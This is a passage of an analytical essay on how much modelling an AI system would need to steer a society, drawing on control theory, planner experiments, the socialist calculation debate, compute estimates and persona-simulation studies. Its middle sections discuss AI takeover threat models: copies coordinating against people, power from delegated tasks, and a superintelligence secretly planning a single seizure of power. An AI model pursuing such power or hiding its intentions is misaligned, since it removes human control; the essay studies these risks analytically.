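Rodney Brooks argued for this approach to robots in 1991, partly by reviewing earlier machines. Shakey, a mobile robot that researchers at SRI built around 1970, used a camera to update a logical description of its rooms, and a program planned its movements from that description. Shakey worked, but its rooms were bare apart from large painted blocks, and dark skirting boards made the edges of the floor easy to find.

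In the 1980s an American military project tried a similar method on a vehicle that had to follow a road. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, and the results were sometimes absurd. Two teams then dropped the model and had their programs find the road in each camera image and steer to stay on it, and both vehicles drove successfully.

Brooks called the world its own best model, meaning that a robot should keep consulting its sensors instead of an internal copy. His robots had no central model, though they could store some information. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review, quotes him as saying that critics often thought he advocated "absolutely no representation".

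He also praised a game-playing program that tracked only whichever bee was chasing it at the moment, without keeping a record of each bee in the game. A grain buyer could similarly look for whoever will sell wheat today without keeping a file on every farmer.

Brooks expected his approach to extend to all of human intelligence, and so far it hasn't. The strongest AI systems are large trained networks, and researchers have recovered representations of boards and maps from inside earlier ones. The road vehicle's task was also easier in one respect, because everything it needed to know was in front of its camera, while a camera can't observe what depositors think of their bank. But Brooks's narrower point, that observation can often replace prediction, has an exact form in control theory.

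### How little a controller needs to see

Suppose a controller has to keep a quantity near a target. At each step, any error grows fivefold, as it did at each bounce of the pinball, and a new disturbance shifts it by up to 1 millimetre in either direction. The error changes from *x* to *ax* + *z* − *u*, where *a* is the growth factor (here 5), *z* is the disturbance and *u* is the controller's push. An observer who can see the error sends the controller one message per step, chosen from a fixed list.

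Say the controller knows that the error is at most 6 mm in either direction, a range of 12 mm. With six possible messages, the observer can tell it which sixth of the range the error is in. Each sixth is 2 mm wide, so if the controller assumes the error is in the middle, it is wrong by at most 1 mm. This mistake grows fivefold, to at most 5 mm, and the disturbance adds up to 1 mm, so the error is again at most 6 mm. With five messages, the same calculation gives 7 mm, and the range keeps growing.

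| Possible messages | Bits per step | Largest error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | No limit |
| 5 | 2.3 | No limit |
| 6 | 2.6 | 6 mm |
| 8 | 3.0 | 2.7 mm |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.5 mm |

Growth multiplies the range by *a* and the message divides it by the number of possible messages, so that number has to be larger than *a*. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that the smallest whole number above *a* is enough, even if the disturbances are occasionally enormous. Their controller checks from time to time whether the error has escaped its expected range and, if so, searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error. By the data-rate theorem, messages that can vary in length need to average only just over log₂(*a*) bits per step, which is about 2.3 bits for fivefold growth.

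The same system can't be forecast far ahead. Even if a forecaster knew the starting point perfectly, a disturbance of 1 mm at the first step would grow to nearly 2 km after nine more steps. Even without disturbances, forecasting ten steps ahead as precisely as one knows the present would take about 23 extra bits of information about the starting point. Steering for ten steps also takes about 23 bits, but the controller can collect them along the way and respond to disturbances that hadn't happened when it started.

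A controller that checks more often can use cruder observations. An error that grows fivefold in a day grows by only about 7% in an hour, so a controller that checks every hour can manage with a single bit each time, indicating which side of the target the system is on.

### Limits of the theorem

In the example, the growth factor is known exactly. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, calculated how many bits the controller needs when the factor is uncertain. If the factor is known only to be between 4.5 and 5.5, the controller needs about 2.8 bits per step, more than the 2.5 bits it would need if the factor were known to be 5.5. If the factor could be off by 1 or more in either direction, no amount of observation is enough in their set-up. But they restrict how the controller can combine past observations, so a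 more flexible one might do better. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (2018) gives a strategy that needs only a finite number of bits even when the system grows unpredictably.

A society also has many quantities that can run out of control. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each unstable part of a linear system adds to the information needed to stabilize it. If a million firms each had a separate error growing fivefold per step, a controller would need about 2.3 million bits per step to stabilize them all. That is less than 300 kilobytes, which is trivial for a computer, but someone would still have to observe every firm.

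The assumption about means is the most important one for a society. The theorem puts no limit on how hard the controller can push. If its strongest push is 20 mm, an error of more than 5 mm will grow to more than 25 mm, and the push will leave it larger than before. Without a lucky disturbance, the controller can never recover, however accurately it measures the error. A central bank that tries to defend its exchange rate after running out of foreign currency is in a similar position.

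The theorem's restriction to linear systems matters less, because *On a notion of entropy for reachability properties* (2022) extends the idea beyond them, to controllers that must bring a system to a target while keeping it within a permitted region. But without knowing how fast errors grow in a society, nobody can use the theorem to calculate how much observation is needed to steer one. The theorem does show that being unable to forecast a system does not prove that it can't be controlled.

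### When AI systems replan

Experiments with AI planners show how far correction can make up for a poor model. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, studied two systems that predict the results of many possible action sequences and score each sequence by how closely its predicted result resembles a picture of the goal. In a task that involved moving a ball through a maze, the final candidates after a small search included a successful sequence in 90% of trials, but the best-scoring sequence succeeded in only 56%.

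In the maze, with a wider search, the system succeeded in 77% of trials when it followed one plan to the end and in 91% when it replanned after each action. When the same system had to push a block into place after a wide search, replanning made almost no difference (67% and 68%). The benefit of correction therefore depended on the task, though in the maze it made up for a lot of poor planning.

Such planners need accurate predictions only a short way ahead, because they start again from a real observation at every step. *HaM-World* (2026) puts the useful range at roughly 3 to 12 steps. Better short-range predictions don't always bring better results. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a world model on a navigation task. The version with the least accurate one-step predictions was by far the best at reaching distant goals, and the other two did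 worse than random actions.

Short-sighted steering has a serious weakness, though. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) isolated it in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* by giving a robot planner a perfect simulator. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that would bring it closest to its target. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away, but only 41% when it was twenty steps away. One problem is that progress can require a detour. To pick up an object, a robot may have to move its hand away from the object's destination.

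When the goal was distant and the model was learned, feedback raised the success rate only from 23% to 30%. Looking ahead as far as the goal raised it to 47%, and following a series of nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. A system trying to change a society a great deal would similarly need to know the intermediate steps. It could copy them from history if somebody had already made a similar change, but otherwise it would have to work them out itself, which takes a longer-range model.

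An agent also has to know when to use a model. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine AI models try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting for real. Most did slightly worse on average when they had this option, and some rarely used it. The GPT-5 models were exceptions, and all nine are now old, so current systems may do much better.

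### Power from numbers

Some writers on AI risk describe systems that gain enormous power without understanding society better than people do. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky bases his argument on the number of AIs that could be running. He imagines an AI system that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can do remotely. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that its developer could use the training computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers.

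Karnofsky compares copies of an AI system to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Each copy would need roughly as much knowledge as a good scientist, engineer or trader. None would need a model of the whole society, just as generals and chief executives work without one now.

Karnofsky's argument assumes that the copies would coordinate against people. To act together, hundreds of millions of workers need to know a lot about what the others are doing, although copies of one system might predict each other more easily than people predict each other. The copies could also build a comprehensive model if they wanted one, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

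### Power from delegated tasks

Others argue that AI could gain influence because people hand it one task after another. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a program. An automated investment fund then buys the company. Each replacement makes financial sense, and each program needs information only about batteries, factories or investments. If every company did the same, people could lose control of the economy even though no program had a model of it.

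Alexander thinks the real future will be stranger than this, but he gives a small example of what local rules can do. Two pricing algorithms once accidentally drove the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence through such gradual changes even if no AI system tried to seize power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar progression, in which AI moves from writing emails to making critical decisions and companies that hold back lose out to competitors. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano worries about systems that are very good at achieving whatever people can measure. A program can raise a measured score, such as reported customer satisfaction, with very little information about the customers' lives.

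These arguments show how people might lose power, but not that an AI system would gain the power to direct society. Perhaps nobody is directing Alexander's economy. A system with a particular goal for society would need to know how its many delegated tasks fit together, at least where they affect that goal.

### Where correction fails

Steering always requires some model of what one's actions do. *Business World Model* (2026) traces this point to the internal model principle, a 1976 result by the control theorists Francis and Wonham. Under this principle, a good regulator's feedback loop must contain a model of how the disturbances behave. The theorem about general agents implies a related requirement for any agent that is good at many long tasks. Even the controller with six messages has to predict which way its push will move the error. For example, if the council's fuel limits bring out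 more worried drivers, each correction makes the shortage worse.

This is a good objection to having no model, but it doesn't show that an agent needs a complete one. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* similarly says that a world model should cover the possibilities for action but need not reproduce the world exhaustively.

Mistakes that an agent can't undo are a bigger problem. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) points out that real-world feedback usually arrives only after an action, by which time a robot may already have hit someone or a program may have deleted the wrong file. A superintelligence that secretly planned to seize power might get only one attempt, because a failed one would reveal its intentions. It would have good reason to model that attempt very carefully, including how armies, governments and other AI systems would respond. The model might have to be very large,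 but it could still leave out most of the society.

Slow feedback causes similar trouble. If the controller's observations arrive three steps late, a disturbance of 1 mm will already have grown to 125 mm. A school reform may take a decade to show its effects, by which time a generation of children has left school.

People would also resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that people would let AI systems take over decisions without challenging them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that delegation threatens humanity's future only if people permanently lose the means to revise it. Christiano thinks they might, saying in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that once people had delegated work to 100 billion AI "employees", almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing the change.

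The argument that a partial model is enough for steering also applies to people resisting a superintelligence. In a comment on the essay by Heninger and Johnson, one reader argues that much less intelligent opponents can cancel out a superintelligence's interventions by observing and responding more quickly, unless it can disable them. Another suggests that if an AI had to keep intervening to maintain its influence over someone, a retreat in the countryside might be enough to end that influence.

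However, speed could easily favour the AI. If a problem grows by 5% a day, a committee that meets once a month will find it more than four times as large as at the previous meeting. A system that checks every hour can respond before the problem has grown by 1%.

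## What knowledge and computation a full model would take

A full model would need a great many facts about what people and firms have, want and do, and enough computing power to work out what follows from them. Economists have argued for more than a century about whether anyone could have both, because a government planning a whole economy would need them too.

### The socialist calculation debate

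In 1908 the economist Enrico Barone wrote out the equations for an economy in equilibrium, which a state running all production would have to solve. According to *Revisiting the Computation Problem* (Cwik and Engelhardt, 2023), he wanted to show how hard this would be. The planners could know the form of the equations in advance, but they would have to collect the numbers for them, keep those numbers up to date and then solve an enormous system.

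Ludwig von Mises added a different objection in 1920. He argued that machines and materials would have no market prices without private owners to buy and sell them, so planners couldn't compare the costs of different ways of making something.

Oskar Lange replied in 1936 that planners could find the prices themselves. In his scheme, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes it in *Planned Economies* (2021), a central board proposes prices, asks firms what they would buy and produce at those prices, and adjusts the prices until the two amounts match for each good. Suppose the board proposes €10 a kilo for tin. Manufacturers say they would buy 120 tonnes, and mines say they would sell 100. The board tries €11, and both amounts come to 108 tonnes, so it has found a workable price without knowing anything about mining.

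This takes much less knowledge than Barone's equations, but the board still depends on firms for honest and well-informed answers. Lange also thought planners could correct their mistakes after seeing shortages and surpluses. As Cwik and Engelhardt point out, that doesn't help a planner who wants to calculate everything before production starts. A superintelligence that meant to finish its model before acting would have the same problem.

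### Hayek's knowledge problem

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the information needed to find the best use of resources never exists in one place. If someone had all of it, the problem would be one of pure logic. Instead, each person knows a little about "the particular circumstances of time and place", and much of this knowledge is useful only briefly. Hayek's examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling cargo ships that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty, and anyone who knows of an idle machine or a worker whose skills are underused.

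Hayek thought that statistics could not capture local knowledge, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in location and quality. Suppose a ministry's table correctly lists 500 tonnes of wheat in a district. A merchant there knows that 50 of those tonnes are damp and will rot unless someone moves them by Friday. An official who has only the table would not know to move them.

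Hayek also denied that the details cancel out. Asimov's psychohistory relied on individual deviations averaging away, as they do in a gas. Economic totals are fairly steady too, but Hayek thought an economy has too few parts for chance alone to keep them steady. Goods keep flowing because people make new arrangements every day, with one supplier stepping in as soon as another fails to deliver. If he was right, a model that contained only the totals could be accurate for years and then fail badly when something stopped people from making these arrangements.

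Prices let people act sensibly without knowing much. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and manufacturers use less of it. Most of them never learn which of the two happened, and they don't need to.

Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that prices summarise scattered knowledge that no planner could gather. His argument is also a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would need a full model of society, since it could read the same prices as everyone else. Prices would be less useful to a system that traded on a huge scale, because its own purchases would move them.

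### Whether AI changes the answer

Later advocates of planning put their faith in computers. According to *The Political Economy of Complexity* (2022), Allin Cottrell and Paul Cockshott argued in 1993 that modern computing had made both Mises's and Hayek's objections out of date. But a faster computer doesn't give a planner local facts, such as which wheat is damp. Gathering those facts requires better ways of collecting knowledge, and technology has improved some of these far more than others.

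Some knowledge was local in 1945 only because it was expensive to send elsewhere. Ships now broadcast their positions and booking systems record their cargo, so an office on another continent can find a half-empty ship. Knowledge that people can't put into words, such as that of Asimov's cotton buyers, is harder to collect.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI can increasingly collect this knowledge too. It can learn from recordings of skilled people at work and find patterns that no person could list. They suggest that Walmart's headquarters, with detailed data from its tills, may now know more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper would.

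Their economic model has a headquarters and two managers who each run, say, a café. The number λ measures how much more productive a manager's effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together, and α measures how productive that effort would be without headquarters, as a share of what it would be with its help. In this model, it is always better for the managers to own their cafés if they can't pass on what they know. If they can, central ownership is certainly better when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. With α = 0.2, this condition is met if coordination makes their effort more than 1.6 times as productive.

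Headquarters also has to be able to use what it learns. For *N* cafés, of which headquarters can handle only *K*, and assuming that the managers are alike, central ownership is certainly better when

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all the cafés, and about 2.4 if it can handle only half.

These formulas assume that AI makes local knowledge transferable and show what would follow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig need separate evidence for that assumption. They accept that AI may struggle with rare situations that produce little data and with things people notice only in person, but they expect these gaps to shrink.

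The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that their model supports conclusions about Hayek and command economies. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb argues that AI could also spread power out, because a café manager might use it to do the forecasting and marketing that only headquarters can do now. The manager's decisions would then leave more digital traces, which would help anyone trying to model a society, but they would also become more varied and sophisticated, and so harder to model.

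Daron Acemoglu, another economist, raises an objection that better sensors would not remove. In *Would AI-enabled communism work?*, published in Khaleej Times, he points out that Hayek was mainly concerned with how people adapt to change, and that adapting creates information as well as using it. A farmer who has never considered what she would plant if the river dried up has no answer for anyone to collect. A very good model might predict her decision, but only from other evidence.

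Computer experiments on planning tend to leave out discovery. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), for example, compares several institutions as algorithms, but in an economy with fixed production recipes, so none of them has to discover anything new.

### What is on record, and who holds it

The world economy has more than 300 million firms with an estimated 13 billion supply links between them, according to *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem and colleagues, 2023). That is about 43 links per firm. A big company may have tens of thousands of suppliers, but it can normally see only the firms it deals with directly, not its suppliers' suppliers.

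Different organisations hold different parts of the picture.

| Record | Usual holder | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| National accounts | Statistical offices | Flows between a few dozen industries | Individual firms |
| Value-added tax (VAT) records | Tax offices | In some countries, nearly every domestic sale between firms | Links to foreign firms |
| Customs records | Customs authorities | Firms' trade across borders | Trade inside each country |
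| Payments | Banks | Money moving between firms | Often, what the money was for |
| Commercial databases | Business-intelligence companies | In large examples, over 200,000 firms and 500,000 links | Most small and unlisted firms |

A commercial database of that size covers about 0.07% of the world's firms and 0.004% of the links. Tax records are far more complete. Researchers have used them to map nearly all domestic trade between firms in about a dozen countries, including Belgium, Chile, Kenya and Hungary. About 170 countries collect VAT, but the United States doesn't.

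Pichler and colleagues propose that the European Union combine its members' tax records with its records of trade between them. The combined data would cover nearly 20% of world GDP. Adding customs data would bring in trading partners outside the EU, and the data would then cover almost 40% of global trade. Pichler and colleagues don't expect regions with strained relations to share such sensitive data in the foreseeable future, so even a very cooperative effort would leave large gaps. A superintelligence might get hold of existing records without permission, but that would not give it information nobody had recorded.

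Satellites and phone networks can fill some of the gaps. A satellite can photograph a wheat field or a queue of ships, and a phone network records roughly where each handset is. Researchers have also used telecommunications data to infer which firms trade with each other. But a photograph doesn't show who owns the wheat or whether the buyer can pay for it.

At 100 bytes per link, the whole network of 13 billion links would take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Even a partial map can be very useful. Using several million links between Japanese firms, researchers modelled how the damage from the 2011 earthquake spread from four prefectures to the whole country.

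To predict how a change in demand would affect production, a model needs data on how much of each input a firm needs. A complete list of who supplies whom would not include those quantities, or show what a firm would do if a supplier failed.

### How an input-output table works

An input-output table lists how much of each industry's product every other industry uses. Take an economy with only farms and factories.

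| | To make €1 of farm goods | To make €1 of factory goods |
|---|---|---|
| Farm goods used | €0.20 | €0.30 |
| Factory goods used | €0.40 | €0.10 |

Suppose households want €10 billion of farm goods and €20 billion of factory goods. The economy has to produce more than this, because farms use up seed and machinery, and factories use up cotton and parts.

If **x** is the list of total outputs, **d** is what households want (final demand) and *A* is the table, then **x** = *A***x** + **d**. In other words, total output has to cover what industries use up and what households take. For this economy, *A* = [[0.2, 0.3], [0.4, 0.1]] and **d** = (10, 20), so the two equations are

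*x*₁ = 0.2*x*₁ + 0.3*x*₂ + 10

*x*₂ = 0.4*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ + 20.

The solution is **x** = (25, 33.3). Farms have to produce €25 billion. They use €5 billion of this themselves, factories use €10 billion, and households get the remaining €10 billion.

With two industries, a person can solve this by hand. With millions, it is easier to start with a guess and improve it. The planner first assumes that total output equals what households want, then adds the inputs needed to make that much, then works out the inputs needed for the new total, and so on.

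| Round | Farm output (€ billion) | Factory output (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 29.8 |
| 3 | 23.2 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 32.9 |
| 10 | 24.99 | 33.32 |

The error roughly halves in each round, so ten rounds are plenty here.

The economist Alec Nove reported that the Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. If each needs 100 inputs, the table has 1.2 billion nonzero entries. One round takes a multiplication and an addition for each entry, or 2.4 billion operations, so 100 rounds take 240 billion. A computer that does 10 billion operations a second would finish in 24 seconds.

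Real tables are much coarser than this. The FIGARO tables, which *Input Output Tables as Sufficient Statistics* (2026) uses for economic forecasting, cover 46 countries with one method but describe industries, not individual products. Such tables are hard to build because of the state of the source data, which *Balancing and reconciling large multi-regional input–output databases using parallel optimisation* (2019) describes as overlapping, conflicting and varying in reliability.

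### Why choosing a plan is harder than adding it up

In the farm and factory example, someone has already decided what households should get, and there is only one way to make each product. A planner who has to choose what households should get and how to make each product faces a much harder problem.

Suppose a workshop can make a coat from 2 metres of cloth and 5 hours of labour, or from 3 metres of cloth and 3 hours of labour. The first method is better if an hour of labour is worth less than half a metre of cloth. But the value of an hour of labour depends on what else the workers could do, which depends on every other product that needs labour. A planner therefore can't choose between the methods without considering the rest of the economy.

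The standard method for such problems is linear programming, which finds the most valuable set of outputs that the available resources allow. Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) uses a formula for how long this takes. With *n* quantities to choose, *m* constraints and a permitted error of ε, the best guarantee he cites for the number of steps grows in proportion to

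(*m* + *n*)^1.5 × *n*² × log(1/ε).

If the number of constraints grows with the number of quantities, the time grows roughly as *n*^3.5. A problem 1,000 times as large would then take about 30 billion times as long.

At the time, good commercial software could handle 12 million quantities in a few minutes on a desktop computer. Shalizi generously assumed one second. But a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different products, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With just 1,000 locations there would be 12 billion quantities, and one plan would take about 30 billion seconds, or roughly a thousand years.

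Adding up the inputs for 12 billion products, with 100 inputs each, would take only 1,000 times as long, or less than seven hours instead of 24 seconds.

Accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't save much time, because computing time depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. Splitting the economy into independent parts would save a lot, but few parts are independent because nearly everything needs labour. A planner could ignore some of the connections, and Shalizi notes that each part would then behave rather like a firm in a market. Fixed costs make planning harder still. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs almost as much half-empty as full, and no general method quickly solves large problems that include fixed costs.

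His estimate may be too high, because the formula is an upper limit for any problem of this type, and real economies might have structure that makes the problem easier. Computers have also improved a great deal since 2012. But the main point is how fast the difficulty grows, and even a computer 1,000 times faster would need a year for each plan.

### Cockshott's case for planning

Cockshott, a computer scientist, argued in 1990 that the calculation was feasible. His program, described in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, gives each product a "harmony" score, which falls steeply if output is below its target and rises only slightly if output is above it. The program then moves resources from products with high scores to those with low scores until further moves bring little improvement. It balanced an economy of about 3,700 industries in just over five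 minutes on a computer that did fewer than a million operations a second. Cockshott estimated that an economy with a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps.

When other writers cited this work against him, Shalizi (2012) replied in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* that Cockshott had shown only that it isn't hard to add up the resources a plan needs once someone has the plan. This is a little unfair, because Cockshott's program starts with limited stocks and has to share them out between industries. But it takes the targets as given and allows only one way of making each product, so it never has to choose between the two methods for making a coat.

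Cockshott returned to the question after Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba, suggested that big data could make a planned economy work. In *How Feasible are Jack Ma's Proposals for Computerized Planning?* (2019), he accepts that a standard linear programming package becomes too slow for very detailed plans, and recommends his harmony method instead because its running time grows much more slowly. Both men accept that full optimisation scales badly, but they disagree about whether the simpler problem is the one planners need to solve.

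The dispute is more about what a superintelligence could do with a model than whether it could have one. Predicting an economy doesn't require finding the best plan for it, since no real economy follows one. Shalizi cites work by Rob Axtell in which people who trade in pairs reach prices close to an equilibrium in a time that grows only as *n*², where *n* is the size of the problem. A problem 1,000 times as large would then take a million times as long, compared with 30 billion times as long for finding the best plan.

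One difficulty Shalizi emphasises is that citizens disagree about what a plan should aim for. A superintelligence with its own goal wouldn't need their agreement, but it would still have to work out how much each product contributed to that goal.

### Quintillions of years or five minutes

Another exchange shows how much these estimates depend on the problem's setup. In 2013 Lucas Engelhardt calculated that the 500 fastest supercomputers would take 10.5 quintillion years to work out the best distribution of 80,000 goods among six billion people with different tastes. Cottrell replied in 2021 that a single machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could do it in about five minutes.

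Much of the difference arises because the time Engelhardt's method takes grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, while the time Cottrell's takes grows in proportion to that number. Cottrell also assumed that a good's value to a person never depends on which other goods the person has. Cwik and Engelhardt object that a baseball bat is worth more to someone who has a ball. If every pair of goods can interact in this way, calculating one person's satisfaction from *m* goods takes 3*m*² + 2*m* − 1 operations.

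With 80,000 goods and six billion people, each pass through the problem would take about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A supercomputer that does 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about two minutes per pass, and would have to make many passes. Cwik and Engelhardt still conclude that the task is out of reach, because they think the real problem is much larger than the one Engelhardt set in 2013 and because the computers would need too much electricity.

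But most pairs of goods, such as baseball bats and toothpaste, hardly interact. If each good interacted with only 100 others, the work would fall about 800-fold.

The data would be a much bigger problem than the arithmetic. With 80,000 goods there are about 3.2 billion pairs, and the calculation requires data on how each person feels about every pair. Nobody has recorded this for even one person.

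### Simulating everyone

A superintelligence could use persona simulation, with a language model playing each person in the society, instead of writing equations for people's tastes. How much computation this would take is a separate question from whether the personas would behave like the people they represent.

Suppose each of the world's 8.3 billion people makes 100 decisions a day that matter to the model, and each decision takes 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). That comes to 8.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens a day. A language model with 10 billion parameters needs about 20 billion operations per token, two for each parameter. The whole simulation would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ a second.

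Nvidia's H100, a common unit for measuring AI computing power, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. In practice, chips run well below their rated speed. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations a second, about a fifth of its rated speed, simulating everyone would take about 480,000 of them.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s in January 2026. The simulation would have used about 3% of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. If the stock has kept growing at that rate, it is now around 40 million, and the simulation would need a little over 1% of it.

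One company could supply that. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If the world's stock is 15 million chips, that share would average about two million chips per company.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Including a long personal history in a persona's prompt for each decision would use many more tokens, and a more capable model would need more operations per token.

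| Tokens per decision | Parameters used per token | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 billion | 480,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 4.8 million |
| 1,000 | 1 trillion | 48 million |
| 10,000 | 1 trillion | 480 million |

The simulation in the first row would also run only as fast as real life. To simulate the next year in one day, a system would need 365 times as many chips, or about 175 million. Comparing ten policies in the same day would take ten times that number.

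A sample would be enough for many purposes. A million personas would need only about 58 chips, and would be more than enough to estimate how a population will divide between two parties if the personas are accurate and people choose independently. A sample is less useful for predicting which town will have a run on its bank, because it might leave out the people who start the rumour.

Each persona would also need the right starting facts. A 1,000-word description for each person alive would add up to about 50 terabytes of text, which is easy to store. But many people have left few records, and the descriptions would need updating whenever someone changed jobs, fell ill or quarrelled with a brother.

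### Finding and checking the numbers

Computers can now do the arithmetic needed to add up an economy or run a basic simulation of everyone. Optimising a whole economy or running thousands of long, detailed simulations may still be too hard. Even those calculations would be of little use if their inputs were wrong.

Suppose the planner's table lists €0.30 of farm goods for each €1 of factory goods, but the true figure is €0.40. The planner orders €25 billion of farm goods and €33.3 billion of factory goods, as before. Factories now use €13.3 billion of farm goods instead of €10 billion, which leaves households with €6.7 billion instead of €10 billion. Households lose a third of their food because one of the table's four numbers is wrong, and more precise arithmetic would not have prevented this.

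A table for 12 million products has 1.2 billion such numbers. If a clerk could check one in ten minutes, checking them all would take 100,000 clerks a year. AI systems could do it far faster where good records exist. But if a tenth of the numbers changed each year, about 330,000 would go out of date every day, and somebody would have to notice each change.

Some of the records would also be false. A factory manager who understates what the factory can produce gets an easier target, and Shalizi says there is no good mathematical way to deal with people who lie to planners. Comparing records would expose some liars, such as a manager who reported idle machines while the factory used as much electricity as usual. Cockshott says his calculations would be only as valid as the data, and he assumes an automatic network that supplies the planners' computer with current information.

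The planner could instead learn from the food shortage. But the same €3.3 billion shortfall would arise if factories were using €0.40 of farm goods per €1 of output instead of €0.30, or if farms were using €0.33 instead of €0.20. To work out which explanation was right from the totals alone, the planner would have to change how much farms or factories produce and see how the shortage changes. With millions of products, it would need an enormous number of these experiments, unless it could see directly what the factories were using.

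## How well language models reproduce people and groups

A persona simulation of everyone alive would be affordable under the lowest-cost assumptions, but it would be of little use unless the simulated people decided much as real people do. To test this, researchers mostly compare simulated answers with those real people gave in surveys and laboratory experiments.

### How a persona simulation works

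Suppose a city wants to know how many passengers it would lose if it raised the price of a day ticket by €2. A researcher can use a language model to simulate a survey. The researcher first needs a description of each passenger, which can be a few lines (a 54-year-old nurse with two children who lives 12 kilometres from the hospital), a completed questionnaire or the transcript of a long interview. The researcher then puts each description into a prompt with the question about the ticket and has the model answer as that passenger.

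Another method is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on real people's answers. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments. On experiments the fine-tuned model had not seen, its predicted distribution of answers was 26% closer to the human distribution than the original model's, and 13% closer than GPT-4o's.

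How the researcher collects the answers also matters. Suppose 60% of passengers like the nurse would keep buying the ticket. If the model always writes the most likely answer, every simulated nurse will keep buying it. The researcher can avoid this by recording the probability the model assigns to each answer, which might be close to 60%.

The last step is to compare the simulation with real people. A simulation can pass one comparison and fail another. It might correctly predict that half of all passengers will stop buying tickets, but predict that commuters will leave and pensioners will stay when the reverse is true. Or it might predict that a price rise will reduce the share of passengers who buy tickets from 90% to 80%, when the real fall is from 70% to 60%. Both percentages are wrong, but the predicted fall of 10 percentage points is right, and that may be all the city needs.

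### Early results

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real participants in American election surveys and had it complete a sentence about how each had voted. The simulated votes closely matched the reported ones for 2012, 2016 and 2020, although the model's training text ended before the 2020 election. The match was much weaker for people who leaned towards neither party. Party loyalty predicts most American votes, so guessing that people voted for the party they favoured would also have worked well for everyone else.

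Joon Sung Park and colleagues built a small simulated town in 2023. Each of its 25 agents kept a written record of what it had observed, retrieved the entries that seemed relevant, occasionally drew general conclusions from them, and planned its day. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Two simulated days later, news of the party had reached 13 agents, and 5 of the 12 invited agents attended. Human judges found the agents' behaviour believable, but there was no real town to compare it with.

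The following year, Park and colleagues built agents to represent real people. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and a language model then used each transcript to answer as that person. The agents matched those people's answers on about 69% of the questions in a large social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81% of their own answers. Dividing 69 by 81 gives the usual headline figure of 85%. Agreement was weaker in economic games, where a person's choice depends on what someone else might do.

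### Predicting the effects of experiments

To influence people, a system has to predict how its actions would change their answers. In the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted differences between groups that saw different messages had a correlation of 0.85 with the real differences.

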